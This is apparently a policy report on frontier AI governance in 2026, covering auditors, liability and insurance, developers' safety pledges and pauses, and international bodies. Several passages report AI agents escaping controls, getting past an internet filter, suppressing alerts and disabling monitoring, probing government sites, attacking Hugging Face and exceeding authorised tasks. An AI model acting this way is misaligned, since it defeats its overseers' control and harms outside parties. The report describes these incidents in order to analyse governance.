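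The voluntary law, SB 813, lets an auditor apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). The applicant must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose its own benchmarks and methods, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency then considers the applicant's staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over false statements or weak cybersecurity. In Stein and colleagues' terms, private organisations can carry out all three steps of the audit, and the state judges only the auditor.

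Neither law obliges a developer to have an audit. SB 813 makes this explicit, though Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A California developer might still want one because a court may consider it, though not as decisive, if somebody sues over harm from a model. An early draft would have rewarded developers much more by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

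Supporters of audits disagree about whether the law should require them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an audit exists only to satisfy a law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more that companies will test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. A law can specify what auditors may see and whom they tell, but it cannot make managers take the findings seriously. O'Shaughnessy's warning therefore applies most to governance audits, where a company can change its paperwork without changing how it works.

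Nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and open the auditor register by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

The Order also told the agency to consult experts on two stronger measures: requiring large frontier developers to accept IVOs on site for periodic audits, and requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks and risk assessments they file with the state. Under the November recommendations that followed, IVOs would turn the state's own standards into test procedures, according to UA.News. That would give the state a larger role than it has under SB 813.

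### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, before any law required it, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators who would work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The external auditors that both companies promised to hire under the White House Accord may look at records once a year, while an embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen. At OpenAI, an evaluator with access to the logs might have noticed the agents' behaviour in the weeks before the July attack, or at least identified the agents sooner afterwards.

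The pledges' usefulness will depend on their terms, which can be judged against a letter that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed in September. The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they publish and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also suggest that a company admit several groups and give each the same access as its own safety staff. Giving an evaluator a desk in the office but no access to internal deployment would not meet that standard.

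Under a voluntary pledge, the company can choose the evaluators, limit what they examine and ask them to leave. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to seven days of events when they analysed the July attack. California's Order instead envisages the state designating the organisations and the law requiring developers to let them in.

People who work in the same building for years can also become too friendly with the staff they are meant to watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, limits how long each inspector may stay at one site. The inspectors are government employees, so the plant cannot end their contracts.

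### Does it matter who pays?

According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators who want a company to give them access again.

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, India. The state required polluting plants to have an annual audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half the plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers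 repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

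This is strong evidence that auditors skew their findings when the audited company picks and pays them, and that a regulator can reduce the problem. SB 813 addresses only part of it. The bill lets an IVO accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses but bars payment that depends on the result. An auditor with a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract if the company finds it too strict.

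The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fee, the repeat measurements or the bonuses. AI audits also differ from Gujarat's. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again in a day and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed unit or limit for a model's tendency to deceive people. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations able to audit them, while Gujarat had hundreds of plants to divide among its auditors. A developer can also put pressure on a non-profit evaluator even if it pays the evaluator nothing, because the evaluator needs access to the developer's models to do its work.

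The comparison therefore fits best where a test produces a number. For such tests, the state could copy the repeat measurements. Suppose officials repeat one test in five, chosen at random, and that a repeat always exposes a false result. They would have a 20 percent chance of catching an auditor who misreports one test. If the auditor misreports five, the chance is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent

Scores vary by chance, so one mismatch would prove little. Officials would have to look for auditors whose results are repeatedly too favourable.

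California's experts recommend that the state consider adopting another part of the Gujarat design by assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay auditors from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. She compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

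If auditors are paid from a common pool and assigned by the state, they don't depend on the developer for fees or the next contract. Neither measure does much to secure access unless the law also guarantees it. If only two or three organisations can do the work, each will also expect to audit the same developer again before long, and may still prefer to stay on friendly terms. Repeat tests by a public institute would help counter this, though the institute would need its own skilled testers and a legal right to access the models.

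## Can private regulators, liability and insurance replace some state regulation?

An auditor checks a developer against rules that someone else wrote. Some researchers would let private organisations write the detailed rules as well. Others would rely more on lawsuits and insurance to make careless developers pay for the harm they cause.

### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require developers to hire one, an idea they first published in 2019. They argue that officials cannot turn broad laws into technical requirements quickly enough, and that companies that write their own requirements do not answer to voters. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

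In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result. Each developer must buy the services of one of them, but can choose which and can switch later. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and can fine it. The government keeps measuring the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on strictness, because they must all meet the same target. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so that a developer would not need a different one in each.

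Self-driving cars crash often enough for officials to compare two regulators' results fairly quickly. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe a year among each regulator's clients, and a lax regulator lets the chance rise to 1 percent. The probability that the lax regulator still has a clean record after ten years is

0.99^10 ≈ 90 percent

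A regulator that met the target would have a clean record 99 percent of the time. After ten years without a catastrophe, officials would therefore know very little about which regulator was lax, and they might have no clear evidence until a catastrophe occurred.

Hadfield and Clark rely on expert judgement instead in their example of a severe risk, help with biological weapons. A government panel would license companies to attack frontier models in search of weaknesses. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its work "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make dangerous toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and review that standard often. This could work, but the panel would have to judge the companies' methods because it could not observe the outcome. It would need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to find outside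 government, and Hadfield and Clark accept that the state would still have to recruit technical staff.

The other danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this too, citing the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. They hope that rival regulators would expose one that cheats, and insist that regulators must face a real threat of losing their licences. But they warn that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. With six frontier developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and would lose half its income if one left.

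Private regulators would also save officials little work at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark imagine officials overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Their model is much better suited to banks or employers that use AI, because there are many of them and they make mistakes often enough to be counted.

### Legal protection as a reward

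*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this idea but would make it voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer that joined one would accept an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law.

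The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover the developer's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a company's internal systems and harms outsiders. Under his scheme, Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the July attack.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer should not be liable for everything people do with a general-purpose model. He adds that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, and that judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards. Tort cases are also expensive. Only about half of the compensation reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

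Ball's proposal would give developers a reason to avoid lenient private regulators. If the commission revoked a regulator's licence, all the developers that regulator had certified would lose their protection. But this would also punish careful developers for a competitor's failure, and the commission might hesitate to use a power that exposed much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

A more basic objection is that developers would join because they fear lawsuits, and joining would remove much of that fear. A certified developer would have less reason to add a cheap safeguard that the standard did not require. It would also need less liability insurance, so fewer insurers would have money at stake in its safety. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. The lead author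 works for an AI insurance start-up, which would lose customers under such a rule, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

Ball suggests weaker versions that would partly answer the objection. The protection could end when property damage reached, for example, $500 million. Or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, as in an early draft of California's SB 813. He expects some companies would decline to join if the protection were weaker. Any voluntary scheme has this difficulty. Hadfield and Clark's proposal avoids it by requiring developers to take part, so they would need no reward for joining.

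### How much of the harm would a developer pay for?

Liability has an advantage over regulation because officials do not have to predict how a model will cause harm or which safeguard would prevent it. A developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to find the cheapest effective safeguard itself.

However, a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

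0.1 percent × $1 trillion = $1 billion

but the developer's expected bill is only

0.1 percent × $100 billion = $0.1 billion

A safeguard that costs $0.3 billion and halves the risk would prevent $0.5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $0.05 billion in expected damages, so a developer that considered only its own costs would not buy it. The expected damages could be even lower, because victims usually have to prove that the developer was negligent. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but the company would still have only $100 billion to pay victims.

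Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, proposes to make up the difference with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When a model caused a small harm that could have become a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the risk it had taken. In the example, the developer would not pay for $0.9 billion of the expected harm. If it had a 10 percent chance of such a near miss each year, punitive damages of $9 billion per near miss would cover that amount on average. If the chance were 1 percent, the damages would have to be $90 billion, almost everything the company owns.

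The idea therefore works best when near misses are fairly common and courts can judge how close each one came to disaster. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would keep them very small for an incident like the July attack.

### Compulsory insurance

The law could instead require developers to buy insurance for the harm they might cause. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurers would then act partly as regulators, though he does not claim they could fully replace the state. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. It could cut the premium by up to $0.5 billion if the developer bought the $0.3 billion safeguard, which would make the safeguard worth buying.

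Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894, property insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote standards and tested equipment. Lawmakers later included some of its standards in their codes.

But nobody sells $1 trillion of cover for AI. The biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. With that limit, an insurer's expected loss from the catastrophe in the example is $50,000 a year, so it has almost no reason to pay for a deep investigation of catastrophic risk, though it still has good reason to check for ordinary mistakes.

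### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

More than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers carry is still in general policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Aon figures reported by Hindustan Times. Insurers call this unintended cover "silent". They did not price the risk, and they may dispute claims.

Some insurers are now closing this gap by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and harm from advertising. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which rules out any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected in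 October and said it would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed such exclusions.

Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. Before insuring a model, Armilla tests it and checks how the customer manages risk, but it will not cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). These checks could make everyday uses of AI safer without any new law.

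Insurance depends on most customers not having an accident at the same time, so insurers worry most about many losses at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could lead to thousands of claims on the same day.

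Insurance can also discourage companies from being open about safety problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to protect executives from lawsuits if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the White House Accord. That might make executives take reports more seriously, or make them prefer not to receive any. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. They recommend disclosure rules, which only a government can impose.

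### A state backstop

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance with public support for American nuclear power. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear companies together cover about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. The Act also caps the industry's liability, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes.

A similar arrangement for AI would compensate victims even if the developer went bankrupt, and might persuade insurers to offer more cover. However, the two private layers would pay for less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Lawmakers would also have to define an AI incident, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts will cause disputes. It is much easier to show that a reactor has leaked than that a model contributed to a cyberattack.

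Developers might also take more risks if taxpayers covered the largest losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could charge a premium and require security measures in return for this coverage. The government would then be regulating developers through an insurance contract, and officials would still need to know which measures to require.

### Industries that police themselves

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of the rules and can overturn penalties.

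FINRA spares the government much routine work, but neither it nor the SEC discovered Bernard Madoff's investment fraud before the scheme collapsed in 2008. American law may also limit what private regulators can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator with the power to shut a developer out of the market could face the same challenge.

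The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is closer to what frontier AI would need, because it deals with rare disasters. Electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but the companies' chief executives see how their plants compare.

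| What helped INPO | American nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident at one plant threatens the whole industry | Partly present |
| Peer inspection | Regular visits by staff from other plants | No regular scheme |
| Insurance | The industry's own insurer uses INPO's ratings | Small commercial policies |
| Strong regulator | Can shut down a plant | EU powers, not yet used in full; no equivalent US statute |

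Nuclear companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so each loses money if another is careless. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backs up INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. American reactors became much more reliable after 1979, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

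AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since the summer's incidents led to investigations of several companies. But they compete for the same customers. Most nuclear operators in INPO's early years sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. An AI developer may gain business when a rival has an accident, and it has trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so limited peer review is possible. The Frontier Model Forum could organise more, but it cannot punish its members.

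Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier developers it covers. The developers would have a financial reason to monitor one another, and they understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. But with so few members, one large disaster could bankrupt the mutual, and the members might agree to keep standards low. A public regulator would need to approve the standards and see the inspection reports.

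### What can a government delegate?

A government can delegate work when it can check the results and tolerate some mistakes. Private bodies can design and run tests and monitor developers day to day, because officials can repeat a sample of the tests. Insurers can set premiums and conditions for covering frequent, limited losses, such as those from a chatbot's wrong answers. Courts can make developers compensate victims when the damages are small enough for them to pay.

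Private bodies should not decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, because most of the people who would suffer are not their customers. Only a public authority can force an unwilling developer to open its records or stop using a model. The state also has to license the private regulators and remove bad ones, and it will end up paying for losses that no company or insurer can cover. Delegation could greatly reduce the number of tests that officials run themselves, but the state would still need its own skilled testers.

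## Do developers keep their safety commitments?

The American frontier laws, the EU's code of practice and the White House Accord all leave developers to write much of their own safety policy, so how well they work depends on how well developers keep their word. A developer can fail by promising nothing, by making a promise too vague to break, or by breaking a clear one. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened, because the evidence is inside the company.

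### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

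Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. This commitment had three indicators: security for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies met none of them. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together met about eight of a possible 15.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some of the signatories hardly develop models. The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies' behaviour, since they might have done the same testing without it.

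The study is more convincing about the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, and much of their wording was vague. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign it without promising anything about its own products.

The promise of outside testing had a similar weakness, because it didn't specify how long testers should get. Wang and colleagues would give a company that allowed three days the same mark as one that allowed three months. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days, when they had previously had months.

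### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

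Most of the leading Western developers published a framework on time. xAI published only a draft, missed its own three-month deadline for a final version, and finished it in August 2025. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed the commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai still had no published framework more than a year after the original deadline. The index's reviewers also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

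The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
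|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Four of the eight companies that were also in the winter 2025 edition received a lower overall grade this time, and one, Meta, received a higher grade.

These grades are expert opinions about good practice, and only some of them concern broken promises. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The detailed criticisms are more useful than the letter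 grades because readers can check them against the frameworks.

Most of those criticisms concern vagueness. The reviewers wanted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their danger thresholds measurable. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could halt a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the company could cross every threshold in its framework without breaking a promise.

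### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework since 2023, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and on risk reports.

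Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is plausible when several companies are close together. Withdrawing a pledge is also more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But a pledge that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead will rarely apply, and Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is.

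The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse the change. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company with close rivals. The new policies are therefore hard to reconcile with those commitments, which the companies never formally withdrew.

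Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets developers loosen their own frameworks, so it would not have prevented the retreat.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of them has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If Anthropic is right that a company cannot realistically stop alone, that strengthens the case for a common rule.

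### When developers did stop

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless halted some of their own work within months, without waiting for anyone else.

| What the developer halted | When, in 2026 | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models, for two weeks | August | The July attack |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | August | Breaches during its own tests |
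| OpenAI: other training and tool use by its most capable models | September | Agents evading controls |
| OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Poor results in internal tests |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It stopped reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and responded by promising more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents, the Los Angeles Times reported.

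A written policy also played some part. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. But the attack also shaped the policy, since OpenAI decided afterwards to rewrite its safety rules.

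Anthropic disclosed its pause on 31 August, a month after admitting that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its policy no longer included the old pledge to pause, so the breaches are the more likely cause of the pause.

Accounts differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, the company was responding to an incident. California and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating OpenAI by then, so outside pressure may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

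GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of internal testing catching a problem before any customer had the model, as safety frameworks are meant to ensure. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. It is unclear whether OpenAI's framework required it to hold the model back or its executives chose to.

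Anthropic could fairly point out that developers stopped even without a firm pledge. The developers also had selfish reasons to stop, since another escaped agent would mean more lawsuits and lost customers. But these pauses were partial, the companies decided for themselves when to resume, and three of the four pauses came only after agents had escaped or evaded controls. Learning from incidents works well if the early ones are small, but a pledge to stop at a danger threshold is meant for cases where the first incident could be a catastrophe.

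### California's first year

SB 53 turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or expanded their frameworks by June, as American and European deadlines approached. Publishing them was the easy part of complying, because much of the law codifies practices that the large companies already claimed to follow.

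Incident reporting is harder to assess. In February, the state's Office of Emergency Services still had no official reporting system and only gave contact details for reports, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The reporting deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law does not define the word, so a company may be able to delay the deadline by investigating its own logs slowly. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and outsiders probably won't know how many reports it has received until those appear.

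The totals may be low even if every developer complies, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. That discovery might meet the law's test for deceptive models. Ziosi and her co-authors wrote in November that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

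The first public allegation of a breach came five weeks after the law took effect. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "High" for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

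OpenAI said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this ability, but it admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks without help. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, later served on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel, so Encode's and the panel's criticisms of OpenAI are not fully independent.

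The July attack does not settle the dispute, because it mainly involved a different model. The timing of OpenAI's explanation counts more strongly against the company. OpenAI could lawfully have changed the framework before the release, but instead it published its interpretation alongside the model, when critics could no longer influence the decision.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the release. It did open a formal investigation of OpenAI after the summer's incidents and had served a subpoena by the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

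The lawsuit that followed in November cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its title page, but not SB 53, even though it allows much higher penalties. The older laws let the state challenge a wider range of conduct. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, while SB 53 only requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. The state could still raise a breach of SB 53 in the case as an unlawful business practice.

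### Which failures can the law cure?

Laws can most easily address developers that promise nothing, by requiring them to publish a framework. California's SB 53 requires this of large companies, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published none by June 2026, and an American state has little practical power over a developer in China. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists ten subjects that the framework must address, from danger thresholds to security for the model weights, but the developer still decides what to promise on each.

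Requiring developers to publish their promises is not enough if the promises are vague. Legislators or a regulator could set minimum content, such as a measurable threshold, the number of days outside testers get, and the name of the person who can stop a release. Courts could also interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. In the Codex case, that would have given OpenAI a reason to clarify its framework before the release. But clearer wording cannot provide a reliable test of a model's independence if researchers do not yet have one. A law could still specify what a developer must do in the meantime, such as apply the safeguards until tests show that the model doesn't need them.

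A law can punish a developer for breaking a clear promise, but only if someone finds out and is able to sue. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach of SB 53, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so the Midas Project could only publish its complaint and hope that the attorney general would act. Employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Until outside auditors have a right to see the company's records, employees may be the people most likely to reveal a broken promise.

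Enforcement also gives a company a reason to promise less. Its lawyers will prefer a vague threshold to a precise one if only the precise one can lead to a penalty. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though competition is enough to explain that decision. A legal minimum would limit this effect, because a developer could not escape the minimum by rewriting its own policy.

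## Which international bodies and agreements exist?

No single country's law applies to every frontier developer. International bodies could help close that gap, but as of early December 2026, most studied AI or collected voluntary promises, and none could order a developer to do anything.

| Function | Body or agreement | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | None |
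| Scientific consensus | UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None |
| Discussion | UN Global Dialogue | UN members, companies and campaigners | None |
| Joint testing | Network of public testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None |
| Reporting | G7 Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | None |
| Binding law | Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Binding once in force |
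| Voluntary promises | Paris call | Six governments, ten companies, four other groups | None |
| Crisis contact | US-China incident channel | The United States and China | Political agreement |
| General cooperation | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Signed founding agreement |

### Agreeing on the science

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how people might prevent that harm. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who also helped draft the EU's code of practice, chairs the report, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The United States backed the first but not the second.

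The experts make no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same summary of the evidence. The 2026 edition found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring than it used to be.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more subjects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its first meeting that its mandate was intentionally broad (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from every region and serve for three years, independently of any government or company, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks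 From AI*.

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The panel found that most countries, even rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. It also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide and concluded that people rarely test whether they work (WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026)). The first full assessment is due in 2027 (Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*).

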